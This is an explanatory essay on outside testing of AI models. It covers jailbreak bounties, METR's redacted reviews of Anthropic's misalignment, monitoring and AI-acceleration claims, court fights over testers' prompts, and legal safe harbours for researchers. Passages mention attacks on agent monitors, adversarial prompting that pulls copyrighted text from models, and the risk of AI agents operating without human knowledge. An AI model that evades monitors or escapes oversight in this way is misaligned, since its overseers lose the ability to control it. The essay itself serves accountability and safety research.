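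The appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for AI flaws in 2024 would suit this kind of dispute better. Its members could run the jailbreak on code that neither side had chosen and compare the results with those of other models. They would need access to the models without risking a ban, and permission to publish their ruling even if the jailbreak stayed secret.

CAISI already has the access and technical staff to do this job. But it depends on labs' cooperation for its confidential testing, so testers might think it too close to vendors. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic, so vendors might fear that a high score would lead to another export control letter. A panel that included CAISI and independent researchers would be easier for both testers and vendors to accept.

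*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software vulnerabilities, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the proposal is probably a later version of the same draft. A scale shared by several vendors would make it harder for any one of them to choose a definition that suits it. But the forum represents the vendors, so a tester would still want someone else to settle a disputed score.

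Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its two announcements don't mention a reward, an NDA or a date after which researchers may publish. The terms may differ from those of the company's biology bounty, so researchers who want to publish should read this programme's policy before submitting.

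## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the company's redactions

Anthropic also lets a few outsiders examine its evidence about how dangerous its models are. The main one so far is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR does some red teaming. According to its *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But most of METR's reviews of Anthropic are broader. Its staff read internal reports, analyse data and interview employees, and may not attack a model at all. These reviews still produce findings that Anthropic may want to keep private, so the two sides have to agree on what METR can publish.

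### What METR gives up for access

METR works by invitation, so it doesn't need the legal protection that uninvited testers want, but vendors must be able to trust it with secrets. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Money matters less in METR's reviews than in the jailbreak bounties. METR relies mainly on donations, and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier labs, though the labs give it a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for their models. It can survive without any one lab's support, but it can't review a lab that refuses it access.

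Vendors have had very different amounts of control over what METR publishes. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication in August 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed the cuts on the forum LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't check that claim, but they know what kind of material is missing.

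Anthropic had more say over a summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) posted on September 1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page, but readers can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored them. None had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a copy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

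Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR marked a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left.

METR was unusually frank about how depending on good relations with the companies had affected its work. It said it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between the participants. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main assessment.

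### The October review of misalignment

METR's October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In August, Anthropic had published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which built its case from eight claims. One was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from more familiar kinds of misalignment.

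For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A more capable model could remove that reason. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

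The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an example of a monitor failing could help someone evade it. But after reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for that. The veto still matters, because when a company has one, readers see only the reviews it chose not to block.

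In earlier reviews, METR had also assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the report with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) did the same for five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and considered whether disclosing the text would have helped the public.

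A check like this can miss evidence that never entered the report. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automating AI research relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. The report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have left the underlying evidence out. METR (2026) did assess the argument, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

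### The November assessment of AI research

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

METR's review of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment and used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis.

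*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try the models itself. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

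Under the terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

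Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a stronger reason than ordinary trade secrecy if fast AI research is dangerous. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down. Publishing instructions for faster research would have worked against that goal.

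But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: malicious people could use some of it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Information about training can be withheld for either reason, so readers of METR's assessment can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to release and how much was only commercially sensitive.

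### How a redacted report can mislead without a false statement

The assessment also exposed a gap between what Anthropic had written privately and what it had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

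In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

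So "not yet by a factor of 2" was only just accurate for that indicator, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

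Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report, went further in a personal post on November 6. Based on the public text and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to her to have already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

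METR, an outsider, was able to reach an important conclusion from a heavily redacted assessment several days before Anthropic announced a similar one. The timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the company was already close to making the announcement.

### Whether a redacted review is better than none

The table compares what companies could do to METR's text in five of these engagements, and what METR told readers about it.

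| Engagement | The company's power over the text | What readers learned about changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed it before publication | Sato listed the kinds of material removed |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently | METR noted only redactions that it judged highly relevant |
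| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR disclosed Anthropic's right to edit |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | METR disclosed these powers and said there were no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR disclosed the redactions and their importance to its conclusions |

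Even the November assessment was arguably better than nothing. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the acceleration was less than twofold. The public also learned from the October review that unpublished examples cast doubt on the monitoring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the November findings led many people to expect faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the redactions among several important limitations but still treats the central finding as significant.

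Readers can't check METR's reasoning or work out whether they would have agreed with it. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent team might have looked at the same material and settled on 1.4 or 2.5, rather than METR's estimate of about two.

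This is a serious shortcoming by the standard that one of METR's own staff had proposed six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) accepted that outside scientists would generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that, as far as possible, they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Her example was METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where she said a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". Anthropic removed too much from the November assessment for its readers to interpret the evidence as well as the evaluators could.

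Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Other companies can copy a safety practice only if they know the details, and they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing privately with a competitor is awkward and legally risky. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can't contribute much to safety standards without the facts. Finally, people need the evidence to judge the evaluator. If METR published only verdicts, people couldn't tell whether it was too lenient, and a vendor could look for the most lenient evaluator.

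A redacted review could do harm if people treated it as a certificate. A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic about misalignment would be accurate but would omit almost everything Jurkovic and colleagues thought was wrong with the company's case. METR can limit this danger by stating what its agreement rests on, as it did in October, and by marking the gaps. Unmarked cuts are therefore worse than marked ones. METR acknowledged that companies removed several interesting details from the Frontier Risk Report without noting the cuts in the text, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

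The November terms were better in this respect. METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. That assurance makes a redacted review worth having, as long as readers treat its conclusion as a well-informed expert's opinion and not as a result they could reproduce.

### From invitations to required audits

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team broader, "employee-like access". The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, on company hardware and in company offices. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese press that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses the team publishes. The lack of a veto removes the largest weakness of the earlier terms that METR had agreed to for the October review. But redaction is still possible without a veto, as the November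 assessment showed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), three of whose 48 authors work at METR, proposes making auditing a profession with standard terms instead of having auditors negotiate them individually. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable reviewer, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Relying on donations, as METR does, is one such way, though it would be hard to fund a whole industry like that.

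The paper grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which is the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

The paper accepts that the public will often get a summary or a redacted version. The full report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Companies could correct factual errors but shouldn't have undue influence over the conclusions. For anyone worried about redactions, the regulator's copy is the most useful part of this plan, because an official who has the full text can ask whether a redacted passage protected a dangerous method or only a reputation. The company can't dismiss the question by saying the official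 hasn't seen the passage. The paper also proposes a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence than check existing claims. The August report supports her point. An auditor asked only to verify that the acceleration was "not yet" twofold could have found that it was 1.97 and approved the statement. METR was more useful because it asked what a reader would take the statement to mean.

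Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. A required audit removes the option companies had in METR's pilot to withdraw quietly if they disliked where it was heading, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders access to the evidence. If the auditor's full report went only to the developer and the published version didn't say what was missing, the public could learn less from thorough annual audits than it learned from METR in November.

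## Courts, the Copyright Office and legal protection for testers

A judge can order an AI company to hand over evidence that METR could only ask for, and can order people who test the company's models to hand over theirs. Judges have issued both kinds of order in lawsuits over AI training. Lawyers for copyright owners prompted chatbots to see whether they would reproduce protected works, and the AI companies then demanded to see every attempt, including those that didn't reproduce any.

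### The failed prompts in Tremblay v. OpenAI

In 2023 a group of authors, including the novelist Paul Tremblay, sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books, and attached some accurate summaries to the complaint with the prompts. OpenAI asked for the rest of the testing records, including the account settings and the tests that hadn't worked. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the published results "cherry-picked".

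The authors refused, citing the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The other side can obtain factual material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. Material that reveals a lawyer's thinking, known as opinion work product, is almost impossible to obtain.

A party can also lose work-product protection by using some of the protected material in court. If the material is factual, the party may then have to disclose everything on the same subject. To obtain opinion work product, the other side must show that the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue and that it has a compelling need for the material.

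On June 24, 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ruled for OpenAI. He treated the settings and failed tests as facts and decided that the authors had given up protection for all of them by using the successful tests. The authors had argued that OpenAI could test its own product, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), Illman thought it couldn't repeat their tests without the exact settings and prompts.

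District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order on August 8. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes the judge's reasoning that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT. OpenAI hadn't shown a compelling need for them. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the authors had to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint but could withhold their unsuccessful tests.

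This reasoning is more convincing for the prompts than for the results. A list of failed prompts may show which weaknesses the lawyers suspected and how they planned to prove them. The number of failures reveals very little about their thinking, and it was probably what OpenAI most needed to argue that the summaries were unusual.

The ruling is also less useful to ordinary red teamers, who usually have no lawyer directing their tests. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) contrasts it with *United States v. Heppner*, in which Heppner used an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent the resulting documents to his lawyer. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither the work-product doctrine nor attorney-client privilege protected the documents, noting that under the tool's terms, users' submissions weren't confidential.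 A hobbyist who looks for flaws through a consumer account and only later hires a lawyer could face the same problem, although Heppner himself wasn't testing the model.

### When testers have to reveal their failures

Another case shows how testers can lose the protection that the authors won. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. By May 2025 the publishers had handed over 4,659 prompts with their outputs, which they said was everything they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the remaining prompts and outputs too, arguing that the successes would mean little if the publishers had needed hundreds of failed attempts to get them.

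In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused Anthropic's request for every prompt the publishers had ever typed into Claude. She agreed with the *Tremblay* ruling that failed prompts are work product, and she found the request too broad. She left Anthropic free to ask for specific facts later.

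Anthropic did so, and on December 18, 2025, Van Keulen granted it much more. The publishers now planned to call their investigators to testify that, even after Anthropic had added guardrails, they could still get lyrics out of Claude with prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen decided that Anthropic couldn't cross-examine them properly without knowing how the successful prompts differed from the failed ones and whether the investigators had used jailbreaks. The table summarises her order, as eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) describes it.

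| Tests | Prompts and outputs Anthropic could see | Counts of each kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| After the lawsuit began | All those submitted by investigators and client witnesses, but not the lawyers' own | Yes |
| Before the lawsuit | Only those the publishers had already relied on | Yes |
| The publishers' search of 5 million ordinary Claude conversations | Anthropic already had them | Yes |

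Van Keulen wrote that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...". The publishers had to sort the results into clear successes, disputed successes, refusals by the guardrails and other harmless answers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) points out that the order also covered prompts that lawyers wrote and gave to investigators.

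This compromise is sensible because a vendor can check whether a jailbreak works once in two attempts or once in 2,000, and the lawyers can still keep most of their strategy private. Judges at the 2024 DEF CON event made a similar demand when they sent back reports with only one example. A tester who may have to defend a finding in court should therefore keep a complete log, including failed attempts.

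Vendors have also had to hand over test records. Mondaq describes an October 2025 ruling on a spreadsheet in which OpenAI employees described and evaluated prompts and ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had asked for the spreadsheet to help with copyright compliance. The court rejected OpenAI's claim of privilege because the document contained no legal advice, so a lawyer's involvement alone is not enough to keep an internal evaluation secret.

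However, giving evidence to an opponent in a lawsuit does not make it public. Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to supply the 5 million conversations, a random sample from September 2023 to March 2024, but let the company mark all of them confidential, partly to protect its users' privacy. The publishers' experts could study them, but another researcher who wanted to check the results could not simply ask for a copy.

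### The charge that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 pages of examples in which a model had reproduced Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

OpenAI said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce. It also accused the tester of exploiting a bug and violating its terms of use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. The Times' lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that the paper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying.

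In a court filing that March, the Times said it had needed only the opening words or sentences of an article to get the model to continue with the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Both sides could be right, since a tester can repeat a simple prompt tens of thousands of times. The number of attempts matters much more for judging how often ordinary readers get free articles from ChatGPT than for judging whether OpenAI copied the articles.

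The Times used this distinction when OpenAI asked for the newspaper's failed attempts. Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit* reports that one of the newspaper's lawyers promised not to rely on those attempts and said that "negative outputs" wouldn't disprove copying during training. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's request at the 2024 hearing.

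In April 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims but let important parts of the case continue. He cited the many examples in Exhibit J, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Times could therefore use them at that stage, despite OpenAI's complaint about how it had obtained them. Stein doesn't appear to have decided whether the testing was hacking or a breach of the terms of use. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2026 changed the test for holding a company responsible for other people's infringement, the newspaper asked to revise its claims on that point in The New York Times' *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

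OpenAI kept trying to learn how the Times had made the exhibit. In March 2026, it asked Wang to order the newspaper to produce the prompts and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI still describes the testing as "a clear misuse of our products."

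By then both sides were running far larger tests. In September 2026 they asked Stein to decide major parts of the case without a trial, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these results:

- OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles. On average, ChatGPT reproduced 2.3% of an article.
- Experts for the Times and two other publishers used more than 250 million prompts. They got the models to reproduce part of the text for fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those.
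- OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text.

These descriptions come from OpenAI, which chose them to support its case, but they suggest that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles. They are weaker evidence about the versions of ChatGPT that the Times tested in 2023, because OpenAI had promised to fix the bug and has since added safeguards. It's also awkward for OpenAI to call the Times' attempts hacking when its own expert used adversarial prompts in its defense.

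The lawsuit gave the publishers' experts access that few independent testers get. They used models that OpenAI hadn't released and settings unavailable in the consumer product. OpenAI turned over the 20 million conversations under a court order. According to OpenAI, the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion, in May 2025. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the publishers asked the court for 120 million in July. But getting such access through a lawsuit takes years and a lot of money, and the tester needs a legal claim against the vendor.

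The publishers say their claim about ChatGPT's outputs must wait until Stein rules on a request for sanctions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The other requests from September were still pending on November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### The ban on bypassing technical locks

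Few testers have a newspaper's legal budget, so the possibility of a lawsuit can deter them. One law that worries them is section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. A person can break this rule without copying anything. The copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act, so 1,000 bypasses could in theory cost a tester at least $200,000.

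An AI model is partly software, which copyright protects, so a vendor might argue that its login system or safety filter is a lock of this kind. The argument is weak for most jailbreaks. In the detective-novel session, the tester never saw the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), only an answer that probably had no copyright owner. Someone who decrypted a vendor's stored weights to study them would be at much greater legal risk.

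Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is preventing lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists, but it may not cover testing for bias, because a chatbot that gives worse career advice to women doesn't have a security flaw in the usual sense.

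For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss, who runs a small technology company, petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination and other harmful outputs. The supporters included HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security research. The US Department of Justice also supported an exemption.

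Supporters of the proposal argued that researchers have to get past a model's safeguards to find out what it does without them. They said the existing exemption left it unclear whether this was legal, and that the uncertainty was discouraging work that clearly benefited the public. Groups representing copyright owners replied that the proposal was vague and that its supporters hadn't shown that section 1201 was hindering the research.

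The Copyright Office largely agreed with the opponents, and the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the problems researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. An exemption would therefore not have restored suspended accounts. The Office suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act.

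The Office's reading of the evidence was reasonable, but it left testers without the certainty they wanted. The Office didn't declare jailbreaking legal, and a court could still disagree with it about a particular technique. The supporters lost less than it might seem, though, because their strongest examples were of companies enforcing contracts and closing accounts, which an exemption from copyright law can't prevent.

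Even a successful petition would have done little to protect publication. The Librarian of Congress can exempt the act of bypassing a lock, but cannot lift the separate ban on supplying tools made for that purpose. A researcher who wrote a program to defeat a genuine access lock might still have broken that ban by releasing it.

The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027. In earlier rounds the Office took new proposals more than a year before the decision, so proposals for the 2027 round would have been due by about the end of summer 2026. A new exemption for AI research could take effect no earlier than late 2027. Its supporters would probably need an example of a company threatening a researcher under section 1201 itself.

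### Protection from lawsuits and protection from bans

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that deals more directly with the companies' power over testers. A vendor would promise not to sue people over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour).

The technical part would probably help more people. Vendors rarely sue testers, but they can suspend an account with almost no effort. Unlike search engines, the leading chatbots generally required an account in 2024, so a ban could end a project overnight and stop a researcher's other work with the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait to see what happens to others before they begin, and who choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, because they are unsure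 how a company will react.

The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not charging good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Because it covers only security research, Longpre and colleagues extended the idea of good faith to research on any unwanted behaviour that a vendor's usage policy normally forbids.

Many vendors already run programmes that give selected researchers special access. Longpre and colleagues think these are a poor substitute, because companies can favour people who share their views. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps applicants get into its programmes, and say that those without such connections may never get a reply.

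#### Whether criminals could claim the protection

People caught misusing a model could falsely claim to be researchers, which is an obvious concern for vendors but a fairly small problem for the legal promise. The Justice Department defines good-faith research as testing in a way that avoids harm and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write fraudulent emails and then sends them meets neither condition. The vendor can check the logs before deciding whether to sue, and it keeps all its legal options against a real criminal.

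If a vendor alone decides whether research was done in good faith, its promise to protect good-faith testers is least reliable for those who have embarrassed it. An outside adjudicator, like the panel that Cattell and colleagues suggested for disputed flaws, would make the promise more reliable.

Protection from account bans is easier to abuse, because the vendor often has to act before it knows who the user is. A tester's request for help with a fake bank letter can look exactly like a fraudster's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart. The vendor could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts in advance, or it could suspend accounts as usual but explain the reason and give researchers a fair way to appeal.

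Advance approval of researchers would keep out most impostors and reduce favouritism, since the vendor wouldn't choose who is approved. It would work badly for someone like Pliny, who is anonymous and belongs to no university. Appeals are open to everyone, but a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision. A vendor could sensibly offer both.

Neither method requires the vendor to switch off its safeguards, so an impostor with an approved account would still have to get past the same filters as everyone else. The approving body could also withdraw its support. These limits make the risk acceptable for most kinds of testing. When the testing involves biological weapons, a single successful answer might be dangerous, so vendors have better reason to insist on doing their own checks on testers.

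#### What vendors have adopted

Vendors have accepted more of the legal part than the technical part. In 2024 OpenAI widened its promise to security researchers so that it also covers research into model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Clients that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their own AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to conflicting terms of service.

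HackerOne's version gives testers a standard text to look for, which is easier than comparing every company's policy. But it protects them only from companies that have adopted it, and only when they test those companies' own systems. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot under the shop's safe harbour may also be testing a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which has made no such promise.

No large vendor appears to have handed approval of researchers' accounts to universities or nonprofits. Anthropic can authorise jailbreaking, for instance through its bounty, and the labs waive their terms for CAISI. These permissions are useful, but the vendor still chooses who gets them, which Longpre and colleagues wanted to change.

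A safe harbour also doesn't release a tester from an NDA. Suppose a tester under an NDA joins a biology bounty, finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it a year later. A safe harbour would stop the vendor from suing over the jailbreaking, which the bounty had already authorised, but the vendor could still enforce the NDA, which is a separate agreement. To allow disclosure, the vendor would have to write an exception into the NDA, perhaps for warnings to other affected companies or for publication after a fixed date.

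A vendor can't waive criminal law. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw. A researcher who gets an image generator to produce such material can't rely on the company's permission to keep a copy for a report.

### One report for several vendors

A tester with full legal protection may still not know where to send a finding. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies can't find every flaw themselves and should make it much easier for outsiders to report them. They called for a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers. They also wanted vendors to accept reports on a wide range of flaws under a safe harbour, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

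The following year a group with several of the same members built a tool based on these ideas. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on four companies' chatbots therefore has to fill in four different forms or leave some of the companies unaware of it.

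Suppose the story about the retired inspector works on chatbots from three vendors, and the tester wants to tell them all. With FLARE-AI, the report would go through these steps:

1. The tester answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system directs the tester to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report.
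2. The tester names the affected models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, out of as many as 30, and the form leaves out questions that don't apply.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report that people and software can both read. The tester can download it without giving a name, and the system doesn't store a copy.
4. If the tester wants to send the report, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models named. These can include the three vendors, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents.
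5. The tester chooses from the list, and the system sends the same report to each of them.

The tester could stop after the third step and send the report by email, or show it to nobody. FLARE-AI doesn't publish reports itself, so the tester controls publication until sending the report. After that, the tester has much less control, because each recipient handles the report under its own rules. For example, a public database may publish it while the vendors are still working on a fix.

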